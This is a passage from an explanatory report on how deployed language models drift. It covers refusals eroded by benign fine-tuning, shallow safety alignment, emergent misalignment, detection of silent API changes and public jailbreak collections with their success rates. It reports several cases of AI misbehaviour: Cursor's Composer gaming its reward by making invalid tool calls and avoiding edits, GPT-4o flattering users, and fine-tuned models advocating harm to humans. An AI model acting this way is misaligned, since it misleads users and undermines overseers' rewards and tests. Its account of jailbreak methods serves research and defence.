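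In a further test, whether the model retained a fact depended on how it learned later facts, and hardly at all on how it had learned that fact. Accuracy on the earlier fact fell below 10% when the model learned the next ten facts through bare repetition, but stayed between 44% and 48% when it learned them in varied form.

The forgotten facts were not entirely lost, either. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact it had once learned. In the median case, the sentence stating the fact still kept 69% of the probability increase it had gained from training.

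### Losing refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also weaken its safety training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. A second harmless dataset, Dolly, had a similar but smaller effect. Mixing 250 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure to 21.8%, but using 1,000 did no better.

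The effect persists in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Most of these runs used adapters and just 1,600 examples. Full fine-tuning, which they tried on two of the models, did more damage.

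Training on general instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly weakened refusals in nearly every model, typically by about 22 points, while training on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly did not. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began to plan a bank robbery on request after training on Alpaca, but still refused after the same amount of training on maths problems.

*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports a substantial loss of safety after fine-tuning on the same maths dataset, in a group of models that included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so it would be risky to conclude that fine-tuning on maths is safe. Different training settings might explain the disagreement. Cao and colleagues also found that repeating a run with a different random seed could change compliance by as much as 26 points. A customer who wants to know whether a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests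 will have to test that particular model.

Cao and colleagues tested whether models that stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning still distinguish them from harmless ones. They trained probes on each original model to tell the two kinds of request apart, then applied those probes to the fine-tuned versions without retraining them. At the last token of the user's request, the probes worked as well as they had on the original models in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with over 90% of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins, the probes typically missed 39% of the harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened.

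So the model still holds the information that a request is harmful, but that information has less effect on its answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognising harm to refusing. A probe can show only what a model's internal signals contain, and the model may not use that information as the probe does. Still, the finding is encouraging for repairing such a model, because reconnecting recognition to refusal is probably easier than teaching the model again to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

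People can also remove refusals on purpose, and Murphy and colleagues did so almost completely in fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Safety training that stops after a few words

One explanation for why refusals are so easy to lose is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

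Researchers compared chat models with their pretrained versions, which had no safety training. At each position in a harmful answer, they measured how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that. They also made the pretrained Llama-2-7B begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, close to the level of a safety-trained model. Pretraining had already taught the model to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training only had to teach it the opening.

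To illustrate the weakness in this with invented numbers, suppose safety training reduces the chance of starting a harmful answer to 0.1% but leaves the chance of continuing one at 90%. The chance of a complete harmful answer is then 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.09%, so the model would look very safe in a test. But if anything gets the model past the first few words of a harmful answer, the chance that it will continue is still 90%.

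Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop a harmful answer once it has begun. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to do something dangerous and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so training never corrects what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) develops a similar theory, in which training exploits the model's tendency to continue as it began.

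Qi and colleagues proposed training on those unnatural cases. They wrote 256 examples in which the answer is harmful for up to 100 tokens and then becomes a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these, along with harmless requests and the model's original answers to them, so that it would stay useful. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give a harmful reply 42.1% of the time before this training and 2.8% of the time afterwards. With forty tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%.

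The new training helped less against an attack that automatically searches for disruptive text to add to a request, reducing the attack's success rate from 36.5% to 18.4%. This attack is also designed to make the model open with agreement, but evidently it doesn't depend on the opening alone.

Peter Henderson, one of the researchers, said in O'Regan's (2025) *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper safety training involves a careful balance with usefulness. In their own experiment, the model's win rate on a standard test of helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%, but this was one fairly small model. His colleague Prateek Mittal said that deeper training would not be enough on its own.

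Researchers have since found other ways to make safety training affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) teaches safety in stages and reports that this suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer. It finds that the effect lasts through the whole response to a dangerous request and barely changes responses to ordinary ones.

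If the opening of an answer matters so much, a provider could protect it while customers fine-tune. Qi and colleagues tried this by penalising changes to the model's probabilities, strongly for the first five tokens of the answer and weakly afterwards. After normal fine-tuning to summarise conversations, the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, it rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Normal fine-tuning on the same data did hardly any harm to a Gemma model, so there was little for the penalty to prevent.

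Cao and colleagues' results fit this account well. Their probes started to fail at the position where the model computes the first token of its answer.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A model that has lost its refusals is more willing to help people who ask for something harmful. In February 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuned models could behave badly even towards people who had not asked for anything harmful. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the interests of users or of people in general.

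*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports on fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. Its behavior also changed in conversations unrelated to programming. When asked open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

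In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that what matters is the apparent intent behind the answers, since adding a flaw to someone's program without telling them is hostile. They also fine-tuned other models to stop refusing. Those models complied with harmful requests but didn't show the same broad misalignment, whereas the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing.

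Other groups have found the effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect with number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil, which often included numbers such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, also in *Nature*, describes a similar experiment that filtered out numbers with bad associations. The sequences came from a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Training on them could still make another model misaligned, even though a customer who read through the dataset would see nothing wrong with it.

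A figure like 20% comes from a model's answers to eight questions, judged by another language model, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of ordinary conversations would go wrong. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that most later studies copied this method, and that the result can shift with the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at its tasks, which the judge may misclassify as malice.

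Their own benchmark uses 3,202 test items to score eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. It leaves out items from the same field as the training data, and compares most of the fine-tuned models with controls trained on the same prompts but with good answers. Across eight open-weight models and thirteen datasets, the controls showed almost no misalignment, so the effect looks real. But two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways.

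Researchers don't yet agree on why narrow training causes broad misalignment. One idea is that the model already contains something like a villain's persona, picked up in pretraining, and that narrow training strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which has perhaps the most direct evidence, identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal signals that exist before any fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal signals before fine-tuning partly predict which questions it will later answer badly. Both results suggest that the training data brings out something already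 in the model. However, Domingues and colleagues note that supporters of rival explanations have used different models and data, so nobody has properly tested the explanations against one another.

There is no complete cure either. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers found that insecure examples had to make up at least 75% of the code data to cause the effect, and that a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it. Domingues and colleagues warn that some remedies only hide the problem, leaving a model that passes the usual tests but misbehaves when something in the prompt resembles its training.

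### Can a model keep learning safely?

Someone who fine-tunes a model once can check the result and discard it if it has gone wrong. If a model learned continuously, every update would carry the same risks. Researchers in continual learning are trying to make repeated updates workable, and their proposals differ a good deal in what they change.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT, introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. Given a new passage, the model writes notes on its implications, and the software fine-tunes the model on those notes. Reinforcement learning then rewards notes that lead to better answers when the passage is no longer in the prompt. O'Neill and colleagues' result with varied examples suggests why rewriting a passage might work better than repeating it. SEAL takes a lot of computation because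 the software has to run and test a small fine-tuning job for every set of notes it scores. The model also still forgets, performing worse on earlier passages as it trains on new ones.

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Google researchers treat a network as a set of learning processes inside one another, each updating at its own rate. In their trial model, Hope, some parts update every few tokens as the model reads, while others change much more slowly. This is meant to let the fast parts take in new information without disturbing what the slow parts hold. Google tested the idea on models far smaller than commercial ones.

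Test-time training also changes weights while the model is in use. In one version, in-place test-time training, the software slightly updates some of the weights for each input and resets them before the next. The reset prevents damage from accumulating, but it also means that nothing carries over to the next input. In this respect, the method resembles in-context learning.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for training agents that are already deployed. The system runs behind an ordinary chat interface, stores the agent's past attempts and retrains the model on them in the background. Reusing old attempts matters because a real situation, unlike a test, usually happens only once. On the one adversarial task the paper reports, updating the weights led to less forgetting than putting past experience in the prompt.

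| Approach | What it updates | When | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Weights, using notes the model writes | When new material arrives | A fine-tuning run for each set of notes; earlier material fades |
| Nested learning | Parts of the network, at different speeds | As the model reads | Needs a specially designed network |
| In-place test-time training | A small share of the weights | During each input, then resets | Nothing accumulates |
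| CLaaS | An agent's weights | In the background, during deployment | Storing and retraining on past attempts |
| Self-distillation | All the weights | After each batch of new material | Can damage facts that haven't changed |
| Reinforcement learning | All the weights | After each batch of scored attempts | Needs a reliable score |

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B, under the same rules. In one test, the model had to learn to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions. Self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. A method that rewrites the system instructions without changing the weights improved quickly at finance, then lost almost all of that gain when the test moved on to biology.

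The ranking changed when the task was to keep up with changing facts. The researchers tested the model on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and on facts that had stayed the same. Self-distillation now did badly, with its score on the unchanged facts falling from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning was the only kind of weight update that picked up changes without this damage, but its gains were modest, averaging 1.6 points. It failed at predicting share prices from company reports, where luck plays such a large part that wrong answers often score well. In-place test-time training made little difference on any task.

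No method was best in every case, and even the best scores on changed facts were low. The comparison used one fairly small model with its reasoning mode turned off, so larger models may well do better. But size alone seems unlikely to remove the conflict between keeping old knowledge and replacing what is out of date.

Updating a deployed model can cause problems even if the model forgets nothing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback, more than computing time, is the loss of the model's certification, meaning the benchmark results, safety reviews and customers' tests that apply to one exact set of weights. It proposes restricting training so tightly that the model can learn while the compressed file its developer released stays the same. This would help anyone who tracks versions, but the safety review might no longer apply, because a model that has learned to answer differently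 may also have learned to refuse less, even if its file is unchanged.

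## Repeated observation of deployed services

People outside a company can't inspect the weights behind its products, but they can send a product the same questions on different dates and compare the answers. Such comparisons can detect very small changes but are much less useful for explaining them. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from the companies themselves.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

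By the summer of 2023, many regular users believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its release that March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm this. They gave identical questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered to developers at the same time. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%.

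A later version of the paper covered more tasks and changed the prime-number test. GPT-4's results moved in both directions:

| What GPT-4 did | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Told primes from other numbers (revised test) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Solved a number puzzle when told to reason in steps | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Answered sensitive questions it should refuse | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Gave an opinion on survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
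| Wrote code that passed its tests exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that passed once extra text was removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Answered research questions as part of an automated agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answered US medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Some answers would differ even between two runs of the same snapshot, because models pick their words partly at random. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey. Running one snapshot twice changed 2.8% of the answers for March and 7.0% for June, whereas 27% differed between the two snapshots, so randomness alone doesn't explain the change, at least on that task.

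Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, questioned whether GPT-4 had lost any ability. They noticed that all 500 numbers in the original prime test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score zero, though neither could tell the difference. They reran the test with 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. When a model wrote out its reasoning, it usually listed the possible divisors but didn't do the divisions.

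The revised test used both primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is about what guessing would give, but the March score is too high to quite fit Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that all four snapshots were equally bad. Their composites had no factors below 30, which ruled out easy cases such as even numbers and may explain some of the discrepancy.

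They argued more broadly that a model's behaviour can change without the model losing any ability. A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for every update. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out an ability or suppress it. The code results illustrate this best. By June, GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its programs, and the automatic judge rejected them. With the marks removed, more of the June programs than the March programs were correct. In the agent test, the March snapshot sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a format the surrounding software couldn't read.

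Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that this is little comfort to someone whose program has stopped working. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. The distinction between abilities and behaviour also matters less for safeguards. Refusing is a behaviour, so a model that stops refusing has weaker safeguards, whatever abilities it has kept.

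OpenAI had labelled the March and June snapshots as different versions, so the study showed how much two versions can differ. It couldn't show whether a provider had changed a version without telling anyone.

### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method for detecting unannounced changes. The method collects many answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as a service today and the same service last month, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

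A tiny made-up example shows the calculation. Last month, a model completed a sentence with "the cat sat" and "the cat slept". This month, it gives "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Score any two answers by the share of positions where their words match. The old answers score 2/3 against each other, the new ones also score 2/3, and the four old-new pairs average 1/12. The test adds the first two scores and subtracts twice the third:

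2/3 + 2/3 − 2 × 1/12 ≈ 1.17

One way to judge whether 1.17 is large is to ignore the dates, regroup the four answers and repeat the calculation. The two other possible groupings give −0.33 and −0.83. If the model hadn't changed, the dates would be arbitrary labels, and the true grouping would still have a one in three chance of giving the highest value. A real test therefore needs many more than four answers.

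In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test also usually detected light fine-tuning, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

They then tried it on nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints (addresses where a company serves one model), 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. The answers from one company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Liang co-founded one of the companies tested, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says no provider saw the results before publication.

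*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used such a test on "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models, and found that one seller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's. Anyone who tries a jailbreak through a reseller may therefore be testing a different model from the one advertised. The paper also warns that a pass covers only the prompts tested, so passing doesn't prove that a service is what it claims to be.

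*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the test every hour for a year would cost about $146 per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with about 14 cents for the paper's own method. That method sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model gives to the most likely first tokens of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the method compares averages. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It works only when the provider reveals these probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, revealed them.

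Researchers checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three were in models with public weights, which users might have expected to be the most stable. The 19 endpoints run by OpenAI showed no changes, which is consistent with its promise to keep snapshots fixed. Those endpoints were interfaces for developers, so the result does not show whether the models behind the ChatGPT website changed.

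*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need the probabilities. It finds prompts where a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, then queries the model at the lowest setting of temperature, which controls how random its choices are. If an update raises one token's score by 0.01, even odds become 1.01 to 1 at a temperature of 1, a change nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, they become about 22,000 to 1, so a reply that used to vary is now almost always the same.

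They monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, the company began sending requests for an older Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. The changelog may also help explain two other changes, which affected a DeepSeek model at other providers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

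OpenAI published two accounts of a GPT-4o update that went wrong, so the causes are clearer than usual. The company rolled out the update in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. It soon became clear that the new version flattered people. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it uncritically praised virtually any idea. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger.

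By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system instructions late that night, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The problem began in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

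As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training starts to favour flattery even though the individual scores haven't changed.

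OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second account calls its explanation an early assessment and attributes the problem to several changes, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may not have been the only cause. OpenAI did say that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released it anyway. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

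In this case, users did change a deployed product, but only through their pooled ratings and a new training run. OpenAI counts this as one of five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each of which involved new post-training.

An outsider comparing the system instructions from before and after the rollback could easily have misidentified the cause of the flattery, because OpenAI had rewritten those instructions as an emergency fix. Fortune (2025) reported that a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted both versions and found differences that could explain the flattery. At least some of those differences may have been part of the repair.

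### Products that retrain on live use

Cursor, the code editor discussed earlier, runs a much faster cycle. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains the model on whether people accept its suggestions.

They give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

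0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the training teaches the model not to answer when its chance of being right is lower than that. The training doesn't require a separate system to estimate that chance.

Cursor needs data from the current model to calculate each update. Once the weights change, old suggestions no longer show how the model behaves, so Cursor has to release each new snapshot and wait 1.5 to 2 hours for fresh data before the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures suggest that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

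Live training can also go wrong quickly, as it did when Cursor's Composer model learned to make invalid tool calls to avoid penalties. Jackson and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Without intervention, the share of requests on which it edited code would have fallen sharply, but the team noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

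Such frequent updates are unusual. GitHub, which also trains its own model to suggest edits, describes several major updates since launch, each a separate release. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say most providers train on fixed datasets or paid ratings and release a new model every few months.

### When conversations become training data

OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. It doesn't train on temporary chats while they remain temporary. It trains on data from its business products and developer interface only if an organisation chooses to share it.

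Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes three ways the company can use conversations from Free, Pro and Max accounts for training, including when people use Claude Code with those accounts. Anthropic will use chats if the user allows it or joins a programme that involves training. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to get better at detecting violations of its rules, including by training models for its safeguards team. Anthropic introduced the current training terms for these accounts on October 8, 2025, instead of September 28 as first planned.

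These policies set out what a company may do with a conversation, but they don't show that any particular conversation was used in training, let alone that it affected the resulting model.

### Do jailbreaks posted online end up in training?

People who share jailbreaks often assume that companies collect them and train the next model to resist them, and parts of this are well supported. OpenAI may train on a jailbreak typed into ChatGPT unless the user has opted out. Anthropic's policy on flagged chats provides a more direct route into training, because a jailbreak attempt is the sort of conversation that a safety review might flag. That training could improve a classifier without making Claude better at refusing.

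Jailbreaks on public forums could also get into pretraining data, since developers train on web text. But there's little reason to expect this to make a model safer by itself. If a forum post contains a jailbreak followed by a successful answer, pretraining teaches the model that such prompts lead to such answers. To learn to refuse, the model needs examples that pair the jailbreak with a refusal, or a reward for refusing, and someone has to supply these in post-training.

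The 2023 ChatGPT study provides the most relevant outside measurement. Chen and colleagues added the jailbreak with the most votes on a large public website to 100 questions that the models were supposed to refuse. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% in March and 96% in June.

Training on the posted text could explain the drop for GPT-4. But GPT-4 had also become stricter when asked the same questions directly, so a general increase in caution might have caused much of the drop. GPT-3.5 barely improved on the same jailbreak, so appearing on a popular website evidently wasn't enough to get a jailbreak fixed in every model within three months.

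Neither the study nor the policy pages identify a specific posted jailbreak that a company added to a specific model's training data. This probably happens, because providers want to stop known attacks and can collect the texts for free, but that is an inference from motive and opportunity. A better test would be to publish a random half of a set of similarly strong jailbreaks, keep the rest private, and try them all on the next snapshot. If the published ones lost more of their effect, publication would be the likely reason. Even then, the provider might have blocked them with a classifier instead of training the model on them.

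### Which layer changed, and why

Two sets of complaints about Claude show how hard it is for outsiders to tell what has changed in a deployed service. In August 2025, users began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run its models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected how the software chose each token and could exclude the most probable one.

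The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. At 0.8%, a test with 250 answers would contain about two bad ones, probably too few to detect. Because the system tended to keep sending a user to the same server, one person could get bad answers repeatedly while another got none, and their accurate reports could disagree about whether Claude had changed. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, partly because its own tests didn't pick up the decline.

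The second set of complaints, in March and April 2026, mostly concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had lowered the tool's default amount of reasoning to speed up responses. A bug then kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its choices. Finally, a new system instruction to keep answers short lowered scores on one coding evaluation by 3%.

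None of these changes affected the interface that developers use to reach the models directly. Monitoring that interface would therefore have shown no change, even though Claude Code users were correctly reporting one. Those users could easily have mistaken forgetfulness in a session for a weaker model.

An observer who identifies which layer changed may still not learn why. In three incidents in 2025, the chatbot Grok answered users of X under altered system instructions. According to Chauvin and colleagues, its developer blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. Some researchers do not investigate causes. *ChatLog* (2023), which recorded ChatGPT's answers to the same questions daily and monthly, assumed that budgets, engineering limits and legal pressure could all lead to updates, and studied only how the answers changed.

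Providers don't always explain changes to their services when asked. Chauvin and colleagues asked several companies about changes detected during their 2025 monitoring. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

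## Collections of jailbreaks shared in public

Outsiders don't need providers' help to study the jailbreaks that people post on public forums. The posts are dated, so they are fairly good evidence of how prompts spread and change. They are much weaker evidence of how long a prompt keeps working, because a post can stay online long after a provider has patched the jailbreak.

### The prompts people shared in 2023

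In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Their 14 sources included three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites that collect prompts. They counted 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way, for example by tagging them "Jailbreak" or "Bypass" or posting them on the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak. As a check, three people separately labelled a sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly.

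These labels were too loose for some purposes. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks in the published collection and found that only about 900 were universal. Many of the others were role-play stories meant to produce explicit content and couldn't be combined with a different request.

Shen and colleagues sorted their jailbreaks into 131 groups of similarly worded prompts, which they called "communities". They counted the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into another, and an algorithm then found the clusters. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, which two accounts shared over 42 days on average. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts and lasted 208 days on average.

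Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread because people copy and adapt them. That may be part of the reason, but in their tests prompts from the small groups worked almost as well as those from the large ones, so luck and exposure probably matter a good deal too.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining and posting them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific account posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

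Prompts typically appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The first version of "Do Anything Now" in the collection appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and variants began appearing elsewhere about a month later. One group of prompts that began on Discord took 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay may have been deliberate, because Discord users had asked one another to keep the prompts off public sites to avoid detection.

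Until August 2023, at least 62% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% came from websites, and Shen and colleagues concluded that sharing had moved there. The largest of these sites was FlowGPT, where users publish and search for prompts. But Piet and colleagues later discarded 1,036 role-play prompts from the published collection, all from FlowGPT, so some of the apparent move may have been growth in explicit role-play.

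### Success rates and time online

To test the jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues chose five prompts from each of the 11 large groups. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's policy restricted, and asked every question five times with every prompt. That gives the study's total of 107,250 test items:

13 topics × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 55 prompts = 107,250

The researchers ran the test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and three smaller open models. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered the question instead of refusing or just describing the subject.

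The jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5, and the best prompt for each topic succeeded 99.8% of the time on average. But GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak, including 96.7% of those on political lobbying. The results for illegal activity are more informative because GPT-3.5 answered only 5.3% of those questions when asked directly. It answered 51.7% with an average jailbreak and 100% with the best one.

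Five prompts had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for more than 240 days. The researchers tested the prompts on model snapshots from March 2023, so a prompt could score 95% in December even if it had stopped working on the ChatGPT website months before.

### After the November 2023 update

A better test of how long jailbreaks last is to try the same ones on later snapshots. Shen and colleagues did this with three versions of GPT-3.5, also adding 129 prompts from the smaller groups:

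| GPT-3.5 snapshot | No jailbreak | Large groups, average | Large groups, best | Small groups, average | Small groups, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, but most failed on the November snapshot. Of the 55 prompts from the large groups, 39 fell below a 10% success rate. The model answered direct questions as often as before, so it hadn't become more cautious in general. Adding a typical jailbreak to a question now made the model less likely to answer it.

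When Shen and colleagues combined the failed jailbreaks with a harmless question, such as what 1 + 1 is, the model still refused to answer, so it was evidently reacting to the wording of the jailbreak. They suspected an undisclosed safeguard, but their test can't show whether OpenAI had retrained the model or put a filter in front of it.

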